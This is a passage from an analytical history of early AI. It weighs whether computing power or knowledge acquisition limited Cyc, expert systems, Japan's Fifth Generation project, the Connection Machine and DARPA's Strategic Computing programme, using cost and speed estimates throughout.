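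Lenat expected the hand-coding to be temporary. Once Cyc had enough knowledge, it was supposed to learn by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments. Yuxi Liu's essay *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), which draws on archives of the project, concludes that Cyc failed and that the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came. Over 40 years, Cyc grew to about 30 million statements and took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Liu finds no evidence that it ever had general intelligence, but adds that the secrecy of Cycorp, the company that develops it, makes it hard to judge.

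Cyc did have commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a version that let doctors search for patients by typing questions in English, and another that looked for insider trading. The second version once flagged two people because an organisational chart showed they had sat next to each other, and Cyc contained the rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. Common sense was useful here, but each new use also needed more knowledge about its own subject.

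Some researchers still think the approach is worth pursuing in another form. At a 2025 workshop, more than 50 of them discussed what should replace projects like Cyc. They favoured an open collection of knowledge modules that other programs, including today's AI systems, could use.

### Would faster computers have helped?

In 1977, Feigenbaum put a lack of adequate computers first in his list of the problems that knowledge engineers faced, which also included shortages of trained people, reusable software and money. But his own results show that added knowledge could solve problems that added speed could not. In one case DENDRAL, his group's program for working out the structure of molecules, still had over 1.25 million candidates after applying all its knowledge about one type of measurement. When the researchers added a simple theory of a second type, only the correct candidate remained.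 Without that theory, a much faster computer would have listed the 1.25 million candidates sooner but could not have chosen between them.

Matching rules to facts took a lot of computing power if programmers did it naively. Suppose a system has 2,500 rules with ten conditions each and 200 facts about the current order. Checking every condition against every fact takes 5 million comparisons, and the program has to repeat the check after each action. At ten instructions per comparison, a 1-MIPS computer needs 50 seconds per check, so an order that requires 1,000 actions would take about 14 hours.

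Charles Forgy's Rete algorithm avoids most of this work by storing which facts have matched which conditions and checking only facts that have changed. In this example, if each action changes three facts, the comparisons fall from 5 million to 75,000 and the order takes about 12 minutes, as it would without Rete on a computer 67 times faster. KubeDojo considers Rete essential to running XCON at factory scale.

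Researchers also hoped to speed up the matching by giving each rule its own processor. *Parallel Algorithms and Architectures for Rule-Based Systems* (Gupta, Forgy and colleagues, 1986) found that the speedup would be less than tenfold, because each change to the facts affects only a few rules and some of those take much longer to check than others. If a change affects 20 rules, and 19 take one millisecond each while the other takes five, a single processor needs 24 milliseconds and any number of processors need at least five. The processors also have to wait for each other after every few changes.

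Two years later, Gupta, Tambe and colleagues (1988), in *Parallel Implementation of OPS5 on the Encore Multiprocessor*, ran rule-based programs on a real parallel computer, splitting the work into much smaller pieces. One program ran 12.4 times faster with 13 processes, so the earlier limit was somewhat less firm than it had seemed. These studies concern the number of processors, however. A faster single processor speeds up all the matching, and by Moravec's estimate of a tenfold gain every five years, ordinary progress would have overtaken a tenfold parallel gain after about five years.

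The market for Lisp machines is a cruder test of whether slow hardware held expert systems back. These were expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used. Japan's Fifth Generation project similarly invested in special hardware for logical inference. Ordinary workstations became cheap so quickly in the 1980s that the special machines were soon hard to justify. Cheaper computers let companies give expert systems to more employees, but they did not add to the knowledge in those systems. In 1987, DEC was satisfied with XCON's performance but found it harder and harder to change, and was writing a new rule language for its successor.

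Cyc supports the same conclusion over a longer period. Computing power became more than a million times cheaper during the project, yet its developers still had to add knowledge by hand. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because Cycorp published little about what the system could do at any given time.

The best argument that computing power held back expert systems is that it limited the type of knowledge they could use. Some systems reason from a model of how something works, such as a circuit or a lung, instead of from a specialist's rules of thumb. One good model can replace many rules, because the program can work out the consequences itself. But Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) reported in *Expert Systems* that systems with this "deep" knowledge were usually too slow for real applications on the computers of the day. Koza's circuit simulator was a model of this type, and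 it needed up to 1,000 processors to be useful. Slow computers therefore pushed builders towards rules of thumb, which they had to collect one at a time. However, someone also had to write the model, and nobody knew how to write one for common sense.

### Rules per person-year

The published totals make it possible to estimate how quickly people could write knowledge down.

| System | Statements or rules | Effort | Per person-year |
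|---|---|---|---|
| PUFF, 1977 | 55 | Under 20 person-weeks | At least 140 |
| Cyc, 1995 | 1 million | 100 person-years | 10,000 |
| Cyc, total | 30 million | 2,000 person-years | 15,000 |

Cyc's staff wrote statements about a hundred times faster than PUFF's staff wrote rules, mainly because a statement like "you have to be awake to eat" is much easier to write than a diagnostic rule with four conditions. Each person at Cyc produced about 15,000 statements a year, or 65 every working day, which leaves little room for improvement. The total may also include some statements that nobody wrote individually.

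Nobody knows how many statements would have been enough. Moravec thought that intuition needs trillions of bytes of knowledge. If a statement takes 100 bytes, one trillion bytes is 10 billion statements, which would take about 670,000 person-years to write at Cyc's rate. They would cost $67 billion at Cyc's average of $100,000 per person-year. If only a hundredth of that knowledge can be put into words, the 100 million statements would take about 6,700 person-years and cost $670 million, a little over three times what Cyc spent. Cyc's record shows that a million statements would not be enough, but it doesn't show whether 100 million would have been.

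### Learning from text instead

People had already written far more than Cyc's staff could enter. At 100 bytes per sentence, GPT-2's training text held about 400 million sentences, 13 times the number of statements in Cyc. Cyc's staff would have needed about 27,000 person-years to enter that many, while GPT-2 processed them in about a week. Many of the sentences repeat each other or are false, and GPT-2 was not reliable about facts, but the difference in speed is still large.

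Lenat's point that nobody publishes common sense turned out to matter less than it seemed, because a program that learns to predict text can pick up much of what writers take for granted. Few people have written that you must be awake to eat, but many stories have characters who wake up and then have breakfast. Current language models routinely answer questions like Lenat's.

On this view, the knowledge bottleneck was partly a shortage of compute. In 1984 nobody could have afforded to learn from text on this scale. If Lenat had spent Cyc's whole $200 million on computers at the early-1980s price of $100,000 per MIPS, the machines would have needed about 16,000 years to perform the 10^21 FLOP of GPT-2's training run, counting one instruction as one FLOP. At the 1990 price they would still have needed about 160 years. Paying people to enter knowledge by hand was the sensible choice until computers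 were thousands of times cheaper.

But learning from text required more than compute. There was no web in 1984, and most of the world's writing was on paper. Even with a free supercomputer, Lenat would have had neither the text nor a method, such as the transformer, that could make good use of it. More computing power might have led researchers to such a method sooner, but it would not have produced the text.

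Feigenbaum's group had also shown that learning could sometimes replace interviews without much computing power. Its program META-DENDRAL started with the most general rule possible, roughly that any part of a molecule can break off from any other. It gradually made the rule more specific as long as the measurements supported it, then merged and pruned the results. The final rules were about as good as those the group had collected from specialists. For one family of molecules that chemists had not fully worked out, they were good enough to publish in a leading chemistry journal. The program worked because chemists had already supplied a precise way to describe molecules and plenty of measurements with known answers.

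Data of this type were the only source of knowledge in some fields. The textbook chapter *Learning Linear Causal Models* notes that there are no human specialists to interview about many tasks people would like robots and computers to do. Other fields have specialists but no such data. A language model would not have learned from the public web which cabinet DEC's newest disk drive fitted into. Somebody at DEC would still have had to write that down and correct it when the product changed, though they could have used plain English instead of a rule with 14 conditions.

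## Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Fifth Generation project concentrated on making computers reason faster, whereas Lenat's staff wrote down knowledge for ordinary computers to reason with. Between 1982 and 1992, its researchers designed computers and programming languages to apply logical rules thousands of times faster than the workstations of the day. The project should therefore have shown whether logic-based AI was held back mainly by a lack of speed.

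The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) paid for the project. A new laboratory in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), ran it with researchers on loan from Japanese computer companies. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, roughly twice what Cyc cost over 40 years. The first four generations of computers had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very large integrated circuits. The fifth was supposed to differ in how it worked as well as in its parts.

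### Logical inferences per second

Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, relays an account of the plan by Koichi Furukawa, a deputy director of ICOT. Committees met well over a hundred times between 1979 and 1981 before settling on a machine that would draw inferences from knowledge bases on many processors at once. The prototype was to have about 1,000 processors and perform between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS). A typical workstation of the time ran at about 100,000 LIPS, according to Akarinohon's online encyclopaedia article *Fifth Generation Computer*.

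A short program in Prolog, the logic programming language with which the project began, shows what a logical inference is:

```
parent(aiko, ben).
parent(aiko, chie).
parent(chie, dai).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first three lines are facts, such as that Aiko is a parent of Ben. The last line is a rule, which says that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. If a user asks who Aiko's grandchildren are, the computer does the following:

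1. It matches the question to the rule, so it now needs a child of Aiko who has a child.
2. It matches the first fact and tries Ben.
3. It finds no fact that gives Ben a child, so it goes back and drops Ben.
4. It matches the second fact and tries Chie.
5. It matches the third fact and answers Dai.

Each successful match counts as one inference, so answering the question takes four. A 100,000-LIPS workstation could answer it 25,000 times a second, and a billion-LIPS machine 250 million times. Neither could determine whether Dai has children, because nobody has entered that information.

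Logic programming appealed to the planners because it treats an expert system's rules and a database's facts in the same way, and because it seemed easy to divide among processors, which could check different possible answers at the same time. Kowalski (2009), in *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*, also stresses its potential for parallel machines.

MITI paid for the work in stages. The figures, which Furukawa rounded, come to slightly more than the total.

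| Years | Aim | Budget (billion yen) | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–1984 | Basic technology | 8 | 2.7 |
| 1985–1988 | Small and medium-sized subsystems | 22 | 5.5 |
| 1989–1991 | Complete prototype | 21 | 7 |
| 1992 | Evaluation and improvement | 3.6 | 3.6 |

### The parallel inference machines

ICOT first built the PSI, a workstation for Prolog, and used about 500 PSIs as its everyday computers. It then linked PSI processors into a small parallel machine, and finally built five models of a parallel inference machine, or PIM. The largest were PIM/p, with 512 processors, and PIM/m, with 256. Their processors had special instructions for the steps that logic programs repeat most often, such as following a chain of variables to the value at its end.

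The ICOT summary *What is PIM?* gives 300,000 to 600,000 inferences a second for one processor and about 250 million for a full PIM/p. That made PIM/p about 2,500 times as fast as a 1982 workstation, and it reached the lower part of the planned speed range with half the planned number of processors. At the single-processor rates, PIM/m would reach between 77 million and 154 million inferences a second.

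These figures come from the "append" test, which joins two lists by applying one short rule to each item. The test involves no search and repeats nearly the same steps throughout, so its results are close to the machine's best speed. David Kahaner, an American numerical analyst posted to Tokyo, saw the machines at the project's final conference in June 1992. He wrote in Yamamoto and Barron's *Scientific Information Bulletin* (1992) that the latest one seemed about to reach 100 million LIPS, and that nobody yet knew whether a real application could sustain that speed.

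Even at full speed, a 2,500-fold speedup does little to overcome the combinatorial explosion Lighthill described. With ten options at each step, it lets a program look only 3.4 steps further ahead.

### Theorems, circuits and legal cases

At the conference, ICOT demonstrated about 20 programs. Seven helped design electronic circuits, for example by placing components on a chip or routing the wires between them. Others diagnosed faults in industrial plants, compared protein sequences, reasoned about legal cases, or analysed and produced Japanese text. Kahaner found many of the applications interesting but small. Their speed-ups were good, and a few rose almost in proportion to the number of processors.

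The most impressive result came from a theorem prover called MGTP. Hasegawa's *Parallel Theorem-Proving System* (1994) reports that it ran more than 200 times faster on the 256 processors of PIM/m than on one. ICOT put the speedup at 220 times, which means the processors spent about 86% of their time on useful work.

MGTP's search method suited a parallel machine. Among other problems, it was applied to quasigroups, which are square tables in which every symbol appears once in each row and column. Mathematicians wanted to know whether tables of certain sizes could also satisfy an extra equation. MGTP fills in the entries that the rules force and, where several are possible, splits the problem into separate cases. Different processors can work on different cases and hardly need to communicate until one of them finishes.

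*Automatic Generation of Some Results in Finite Algebra* (Fujita, 1993) describes work on seven problems of this kind, several of them previously open. But the PIM machines were not essential to progress in this area. CSPLib, a collection of test problems, lists three programs from outside ICOT, along with MGTP, as having solved open quasigroup problems.

In *Report on ICOT*, Stickel (1992), an American researcher who had helped with the theorem prover MGTP, described steady progress on a set of difficult challenge problems. ICOT's researchers first solved them using many rules of thumb, then without those rules but with poor speed-ups, and finally without them and with nearly proportional speed-ups. He still called the main version of MGTP a "niche theorem prover", well suited to only one class of problems.

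Better methods also helped MGTP more than extra processors could have. Hasegawa reports that a later version, which used negative facts to rule out possibilities early, cut the search by orders of magnitude on some problems. A thousandfold cut would be about four times the largest speedup that PIM/m's 256 processors could give.

### The verdicts of 1992

The *New York Times* reported in June 1992 that the project was ending without having met many of its ambitious goals or produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. A picture caption in the story, which Watkins reprints in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, quotes Kazuhiro Fuchi, the head of ICOT's research centre, as saying that critics attack the project "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

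In the speech as Yamamoto and Barron print it, Fuchi was describing the critics' opinion, which he thought rested on a false impression of what ICOT had set out to do. The sentence reads like a confession on its own, but the argument around it is plainly a defence. Fuchi may have departed from this text when he spoke.

He traced the false impression to a 1981 conference where the planners discussed their dreams for computing, which the press reported as promises. He said the plans were much more modest by the time the project began. ICOT had dropped machine translation, because nobody could complete a highly intelligent system in ten years and some companies had already started on simpler ones. It had also dropped most pattern recognition, because another national project had just spent ten years on it. He thought the results needed about five more years before industry could use them.

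Fuchi had said much the same earlier, telling Creative Computing (1984) that the purpose was basic technology and that companies could look after short-term benefits themselves. But he also said the real impact would be on personal computers, and in 1992 most of ICOT's software ran only on ICOT's own machines.

Kahaner agreed that the impossibly high expectations had come from the West. He thought ICOT's logic programming systems were probably the best in the world, and that the project had done a great deal for Japanese computer science, which had been weak ten years before. Almost 200 Japanese researchers had worked at ICOT, usually for three or four years before returning to their home institutions. He counted the lack of real applications against the project. When he and his colleagues asked industrial officials how it had affected their companies, the officials politely answered "not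 much".

ICOT also asked foreign researchers to evaluate the project. Uchida and Fuchi explain in *Preface* that these researchers had collaborated with ICOT, so they were hardly neutral. Shapiro (1992), one of the evaluators, compared the meeting to "psychological warfare" in which a "Logic Programming Mafia" urged two MITI officials to keep ICOT open. The evaluators' praise therefore deserves somewhat less weight, while their criticisms deserve more than an opponent's would.

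Shapiro thought ICOT had reached its technological goals. Its applications had shown that the approach was practical but not that it was better than the alternatives. He blamed this partly on the schedule, which left little time for applications once the machines were ready, but more on ICOT's use of its own staff to write the applications. He wanted people who needed an application to develop it.

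In *Report on FGCS Project*, Gallaire, who had directed a European laboratory with a similar programme, called the project's scientific success indisputable. He had expected to see some actual use by the end, but found few real applications, no direct benefit to computer makers and only promising signs of influence on other fields. He thought the researchers had relied more on the power of parallel machines than on new ideas, and that parallelism could not solve every difficult problem.

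Other evaluators defended the project more warmly. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, thanked the Japanese researchers for an important experiment. Nobody had known in advance that speed-ups on such programs would be nearly proportional to the number of processors. Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, believed several of ICOT's claims for its language but warned that people outside Japan, perhaps looking for an excuse to call the project a failure, would regard them as unproven.

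The leading participants published personal essays about the project the following year in *Communications of the ACM*, under the title *The Fifth Generation Project* (Shapiro, Warren and colleagues, 1993). The contributors included Fuchi, Kowalski and Furukawa, along with Kazunori Ueda and Takashi Chikayama, who had designed the project's later languages. In his other account, which Kahaner reproduces, Furukawa treats the invention of a new programming language as the project's most important achievement and does not mention intelligence among the achievements.

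### Why Prolog gave way to another language

The new language solved a problem with parallel computing, but it gave up the automatic search that had made Prolog attractive for AI. In Prolog, the programmer states the facts and rules, and the computer searches for an answer, going back to try another choice when one leads nowhere. One processor can do this easily by keeping a list of its choices. It is much harder when hundreds of processors have already passed on results that depend on a choice one of them must now undo. Prolog also had no way to describe several activities that run at once and exchange messages, which an operating system for a parallel machine needs.

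*Parallelism in Logic Programming* (Ueda, 1989) compares two approaches to parallelism. The system can look for opportunities to run ordinary logic programs in parallel, or the programmer can write separate processes that communicate. ICOT chose the second. Ueda designed Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC), which became the basis of ICOT's main language, KL1.

In GHC, each rule begins with a test called a guard. Several rules may apply to the same step, but once one passes its guard, the computer commits to it and drops the others for good. If the family program were written this way, it could commit to Ben, find that he has no children, and stop without reaching Dai. To get the right answer, the programmer has to write a procedure that collects all of Aiko's children and examines each one.

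ICOT's programmers could still write searches, as they did in MGTP, but they had to design each one themselves. They sometimes had to rebuild other parts of logic programming too. Stickel describes a second version of MGTP for which researchers had to write their own KL1 routine to match expressions that contain variables, which Prolog does automatically. This caused a serious slowdown on a machine built to run logic programs quickly.

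Ueda's *Concurrent Logic/Constraint Programming* acknowledges that many people think languages like GHC have little to do with the rest of logic programming. Gallaire did not criticise ICOT's choice of such a language, because he thought it was too early to know whether parallel versions of Prolog would work on large problems. ICOT also used KL1 very successfully for one job, writing a complete operating system.

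The change of language may explain why some programs were hard to write, but it probably didn't make the project's programs much less intelligent. Researchers elsewhere kept using Prolog, with its automatic search, and did not build broadly intelligent programs either.

### Ordinary computers catch up

The *New York Times* attributed the disappointment to the computer industry's rapid shift away from the kind of machine that had seemed a wise choice in 1982. ICOT's processors also shared the Lisp machines' weakness, because ordinary processors improved so quickly.

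*Outline of 5 modules of PIM* gives cycle times of 60 and 65 nanoseconds for the processors in PIM/p and PIM/m, or 15 to 17 million cycles a second. The ordinary chips in a Connection Machine that TOP500 lists for 1993 ran at 32 million. Cycle counts are only a rough guide, because ICOT's processors did more for a logic program in each cycle. But ICOT rated all of PIM/p at 3.6 billion ordinary instructions a second, or about 7 million instructions per second (MIPS) per processor. About seven desktop computers of 1998 matched PIM/p's total, at Moravec's figure of 500 MIPS each.

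The need for special hardware also made ICOT's software hard for others to use. In 1992 MITI released more than 70 programs for free, but most of them needed a PSI or a PIM. Shapiro reports that everyone at the evaluation seemed to agree this dependence had reduced the project's impact, and that some thought spending so much on hardware had been a mistake. A two-year follow-on project then moved KL1 to ordinary computers. The two largest machines are now in the National Science Museum in Tokyo, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. Some of the software no longer runs, according to the FGCS Digital Archive.

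MITI had already had a similar disappointment. *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (Cusumano, 1989) describes a 7.5-billion-yen project, begun in 1976, to automate software writing. The companies designed tools for an uncommon programming language and a way of working that was going out of use, and they kept to the plan as the industry changed.

None of this explains why logic-based AI stayed narrow. Cheaper ordinary processors made ICOT's machines unnecessary, but they also gave every Prolog user the speed that ICOT had spent a decade working toward. If lack of speed had been holding the field back, it should have advanced rapidly on desktop computers a few years later.

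### Knowledge and learning from data

A better explanation is that faster inference did not ease the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, because people still had to write the facts and rules. MGTP, ICOT's most successful program, could start from only a few equations. Programs that depended on a large body of human knowledge, such as those for law and language, remained prototypes. The comparison is loose because MGTP, a theorem prover, also suited the machine best, but it is hard to see how more inferences per second would have given the legal program more cases to reason from.

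Programs that acquire knowledge from data were also not central to the project. Furukawa lists eight areas of basic research in AI and software, and only one, induction, is about drawing general rules from examples. Perhaps only one program at the final conference, which extracted recurring patterns, learned from data in any strong sense.

ICOT mostly left out pattern recognition, the area where learning from data later worked best. One reason Fuchi gave for dropping it was an earlier national project, which received about 22 billion yen from 1971 to 1980. Cusumano writes that this project concentrated on recognising Japanese characters, and that Toshiba and Fujitsu used some of the results in products such as machines that read addresses for the post office. LeCun's group published its zip-code network in 1989, the first year of ICOT's final stage.

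### A test of inference speed

The project made inference about 2,500 times faster. It left the amount of knowledge almost unchanged and, apart from a change of programming language, kept using logic-based methods. Theorem proving and circuit design became faster, but there was no sign of the general gain in ability that the "compute alone" claim predicts for logic-based AI.

This evidence is not decisive, because the full machines were ready only near the end of the project, so nobody had years to experiment with them, and 250 million LIPS may still have been too slow. Later history weakens both objections. Ordinary desktop computers passed PIM/p's 3.6 billion instructions a second in the early 2000s, and researchers have since had two decades to run logic programs at that speed or much faster. These programs are now useful for checking proofs, scheduling and verifying chips, but they still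 depend on people to state the problem.

The project is much weaker evidence about neural networks, because they had no real part in it. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, PIM/p could have repeated the 1989 zip-code run in about 18 seconds and trained LeNet 5 in about 11 minutes, but AlexNet would have taken at least four years. The real times would surely have been longer, since ICOT designed its processors for symbols rather than decimal arithmetic. Even at a hundredth of that speed, though, the zip-code run would have taken half an hour instead of three days. In 1992, PIM/p was probably fast enough for useful experiments on handwritten digits but far too slow for photographs.

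## The Connection Machine and the US Strategic Computing programme

The Connection Machine is a better test of neural networks than ICOT's computers, because its inventor says he wanted it to simulate them. Danny Hillis proposed the machine in 1981 as a graduate student in MIT's AI laboratory. In *Danny Hillis interview* (Thiel, 2016), he reasons that the brain can recognise things with very slow parts because so many of them work at once, so a computer with a great many slow processors should be able to do the same.

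By Moravec's figures, a single AI program had only about 1 MIPS of computing power until 1990. The first Connection Machine could do 1,000 MIPS in 1986, so at least a few AI researchers escaped the shortage he described. Hillis, Minsky and Sheryl Handler founded Thinking Machines in 1983 to build the Connection Machine. The following year DARPA, the US military's agency for advanced research, agreed to pay $3 million for a prototype, which helped the company raise another $16 million from investors.

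### One processor for each concept

The first model, the CM-1, had up to 65,536 processors. Each handled one bit at a time and had its own 4,096 bits of memory. An ordinary computer, the host, sent the same instruction to every processor, and each one either carried it out on its own data or ignored it. The processors could send each other messages, which arrived in at most 16 steps.

Hillis designed this arrangement largely for semantic networks, which store knowledge as links between concepts. Suppose a network contains the facts that Rex is a spaniel, spaniels and poodles are dogs, and dogs bark, with each concept in its own processor. To find everything that barks, the machine does the following:

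1. The host tells every processor that stores the fact "barks" to mark itself, and "dog" does.
2. It tells every concept with an "is a" link to a marked concept to mark itself, and "spaniel" and "poodle" do.
3. It repeats the instruction, and "Rex" marks itself.
4. It repeats the instruction once more, finds no new marks, and asks the marked processors to report.

This takes four rounds whether the network holds ten concepts or 60,000, while an ordinary computer would have to visit the concepts one by one. But the machine could follow only links that somebody had entered, so it did not ease the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Each concept also had to fit into 4,096 bits, or about 80 words of text.

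A neural network can be spread over the machine in a similar way, with a weight in each processor. The host makes all the processors multiply their weights by the incoming numbers, and the machine then adds up the products. The CM-1 was slow at this because a one-bit processor needs about 1,000 steps to multiply two 32-bit numbers, so all 65,536 processors together averaged only about 64 multiplications per step. The next model solved this with floating-point units, which do arithmetic on fractional numbers directly.

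| Machine | Announced | Processors | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM-1 | April 1986 | 65,536 one-bit | 1,000 MIPS |
| CM-2 | April 1987 | 65,536 one-bit, with 2,048 floating-point units | 2.5 billion FLOP/s |
| CM-5 | November 1991 | Standard 32-bit processors | About 1 trillion FLOP/s, as advertised |

The CM-5 figure was what the design could reach in principle, far above the speed of any machine in use at the time.

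Many engineers told Hillis that such machines could never work, citing an argument by the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a program takes 100 seconds on one processor, and one of those seconds cannot be divided among processors, it still takes just over a second on 65,536 processors, which is only about 100 times faster. In Web of Stories' *Proving Amdahl's Law wrong*, recorded in 2016, Hillis answers that people with bigger machines solve bigger problems. If the data grow a thousandfold and the indivisible second stays the same, one processor needs 99,001 seconds and the Connection Machine needs 2.5, which makes it about 39,000 times faster.

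Hillis was right, but his answer also means that the machine was worthwhile only for very large problems, which few AI researchers had in the 1980s. The zip-code network of 1989, for example, learned from 7,291 digits, far fewer than the machine had processors.

### From AI to oil and aircraft

According to *Thinking Machines Corporation*, a report by MIT students who interviewed former staff in 1997, the company's first customers were AI researchers. They soon ran into the CM-1's limits, including its small memory, lack of floating-point arithmetic and slow input and output. Gerald Salton, a specialist in text search, tried the machine for this and called the results "horrible". Craig Stanfill, a researcher at the company, thought it was a toy for many of its intended uses.

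Thinking Machines fixed most of these faults in the CM-2, but the market was still poor. Few businesses wanted to buy AI, and university AI laboratories got large discounts. Hillis had hoped that the machine would make common-sense reasoning possible, and he later said he had been naive about how hard that was. The company found that the old problems of AI needed new algorithms as well as new hardware.

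Scientists and oil companies, by contrast, wanted the machine as soon as it could do floating-point arithmetic and run FORTRAN, the language they programmed in. They used it to simulate fluid flow and the movement of waves through rock. By 1989 the company no longer mentioned AI when it described itself.

This change of customers is good evidence about what each field lacked. Engineers already had the equations for fluid flow and needed speed to solve them in more detail, so a faster computer improved their results almost at once. AI researchers had no comparable equations for common sense, and a computer a thousand times faster did not provide them.

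The company failed despite its new customers. Roland and Shiman (2002) report in *Strategic Computing* that its revenue peaked at $92 million in 1992, that it lost $20 million in 1993, and that it filed for bankruptcy protection in August 1994. The explanations they collected include extravagance, a power struggle at the top, competition from larger companies and dependence on government buyers. Another was that the machines were very hard to program, and many seem to have sat idle in laboratories for lack of software.

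### "Thousands of times too slow"

With the Connection Machine, some of the best AI researchers in the United States had a computer a thousand times faster than their colleagues' machines, but it brought no breakthrough. This seems to show that AI did not lack computing power. Hillis disagrees, at least about neural networks. He told Web of Stories that people had tried them on the machine, but it was "thousands of times too slow". He said the algorithms were much the same as those that later succeeded, and that he was only off by a factor of a thousand, or perhaps a million.

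AlexNet's two graphics cards were rated at 3.2 trillion FLOP/s, about 1,300 times the speed of the CM-2, so a factor of a thousand is about right for a network that learns from photographs in a week. A factor of a million would give 2.5 quadrillion FLOP/s, about as much as two or three of the Nvidia H100 chips that now train language models. Hillis mentioned Google DeepMind's systems in the same answer, so he may have been thinking of something closer to those.

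He was wrong about some uses of neural networks, though. The table shows how long a full CM-2, running at 17% of its rated speed, would have taken to complete training runs from earlier sections.

| Training run | Time on a CM-2 |
|---|---|
| Zip-code network, 1989 | 2.5 minutes |
| LeNet 5, mid-1990s | 1.5 hours |
| IDSIA's largest digit network, 2010 | About 6 months |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 35 years |
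| GPT-2, 2019 | 75,000 years |

The real times might have been longer, since small networks are hard to spread over so many processors. Even so, a laboratory with a CM-2 could probably have tried dozens of digit-reading networks a day in 1988, years before Bell Labs built LeNet 5. The machine was fast enough for handwriting, but the laboratory would have lacked the 60,000 digits of MNIST and the methods for preventing overfitting. For photographs, the CM-2 was far too slow.

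Hillis had given Thiel a somewhat different account two months before the other recording. He said that neural networks started to work when computers were thousands of times faster and data had also become much more available. This is the "compute among others" claim, whereas his remark about being off by a factor comes close to "compute alone". He remembered the demonstrations on the machine as "pretty crude", with networks that could recognise a hammer or a pair of pliers.

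He may also remember neural networks as more important to the project than they were at the time. In 1984 the company's research director listed its main interests as reasoning, knowledge representation, language understanding, signal processing and machine vision. The early advertisements were for language and knowledge programs, and the machine's only high-level language was a version of Lisp. The designers also left out floating-point arithmetic, which they would hardly have done if their main aim had been to train neural networks. The lack of a breakthrough is therefore mostly evidence about symbolic AI, which Hillis and his colleagues designed the CM-1 for and spent most of their effort on.

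### A billion dollars for machine intelligence

The Connection Machine was the best-known product of Strategic Computing, a programme on which DARPA spent an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. The programme tried to produce intelligent machines by developing chips, computers and AI software together. DARPA justified it to Congress partly as a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. The agency commissioned Roland and Shiman's history of the programme, but withdrew its support before they finished and never gave them full access to its records. Their account probably reflects the agency's point of view less than an official history would, though it relies heavily on what former staff chose to tell them.

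Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, forecast that intelligent software would need computers about a thousand times faster than those of 1983 to keep up with events. The planners aimed to build machines that could execute ten billion instructions a second and see, hear, speak and think like a person.

If one instruction counts as one FLOP, a machine running at the target speed could have run a trained AlexNet on about seven photographs a second, which is enough for a slow vehicle, but training the network would have taken a year and a half. The planners expected people to write down what the machine needed to know, as in an expert system, rather than have it learn in this way. They expected speed to make the resulting programs useful.

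### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The programme's most visible project was a self-driving vehicle. The aerospace company Martin Marietta built it, and the University of Maryland wrote its first vision software. DARPA estimated that the finished vehicle would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second for adequate vision, while computers in 1983 could run 30 to 40 million.

In May 1985 the Autonomous Land Vehicle followed about a kilometre of paved road near Denver in just under 18 minutes, a slow walking pace. In the summer of 1987 it crossed open country on a route that its own software had planned. By that November it averaged 14 kilometres an hour, reached 20, and steered around plastic dustbins. Better computers, a laser range finder and a great deal of new software all contributed to these gains.

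But the vehicle was unreliable. Shadows, patches of fresh asphalt, dirt on the road and low autumn sun reflected by pebbles all confused its vision system, and the vehicle could behave differently from one month to the next. The engineers tried several methods for finding the road, but each worked only in some conditions.

| Method | Problem | Would a faster computer have solved it? |
|---|---|---|
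| Vanishing point | Sometimes calculated that the road folded back under itself | No |
| Flat earth | Worked only on flat ground | No |
| Hill and dale | Failed on curves | No |
| Zero bank | Coped with curves but ran too slowly | Yes |

The last column is a judgement based on Roland and Shiman's descriptions. More speed might also have let the vehicle run several methods at once and compare their answers, but somebody would still have had to write a rule for choosing between them. In 1991, Carnegie Mellon researchers working on a rival vehicle still thought that no single vision system could handle every type of road.

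### Where speed helped

Of all the areas of AI, vision improved least with the extra computing power. The machines could process the images, but nobody had a reliable method for turning millions of pixels into a description of the scene.

Speech recognition did much better than vision. It met or exceeded the goals set in 1983, partly because researchers could run their programs on faster machines. Programs that understood written language met or exceeded their 1983 goals too. Speech was also the area in which programs, such as Sphinx II, already learned from large collections of examples. Methods that learn from examples can readily use more speed, which may be why the same investment brought such different results in speech and vision.

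Expert systems had mixed results. The navy got two useful planning systems for its Pacific headquarters, where officers tested each version and told the developers what to change. DART, a program for planning military transport, reportedly saved enough money in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything the programme had spent on AI. But DARPA also wanted a general-purpose expert system that companies could adapt to any subject, and its contractors never managed to combine the necessary types of reasoning in one program.

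The Pilot's Associate needed several of these technologies at once. Five expert systems were to plan the mission, check the aircraft, assess threats, suggest tactics and manage communication with a fighter pilot, who would speak to the computer in a noisy cockpit. The project produced some useful components, but DARPA ended it before they became a working assistant.

### Why the parts did not come together

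The original plan was a pyramid in which better chips would make faster computers possible, these would run better AI software, and the software would go into the vehicles and assistants at the top. Roland and Shiman conclude that the parts never connected, and most of the reasons they give have little to do with computing power.

Martin Marietta won its contract in August 1984 and had to show a moving vehicle nine months later, before some of the university researchers who were supposed to supply its vision software had signed their contracts. It therefore bought standard equipment, and the first vehicle ran on a commercial image processor and a few circuit boards with the same Intel processor as an ordinary personal computer.

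Public demonstrations then came to dominate the project. The engineers could not risk an untried program that might drive the vehicle off the road in front of reporters, so they chose methods that would pass the next test. University researchers who wanted to use the vehicle for experiments found it busy. The researchers also used different computers and programming languages, and most had little interest in making their programs work together.

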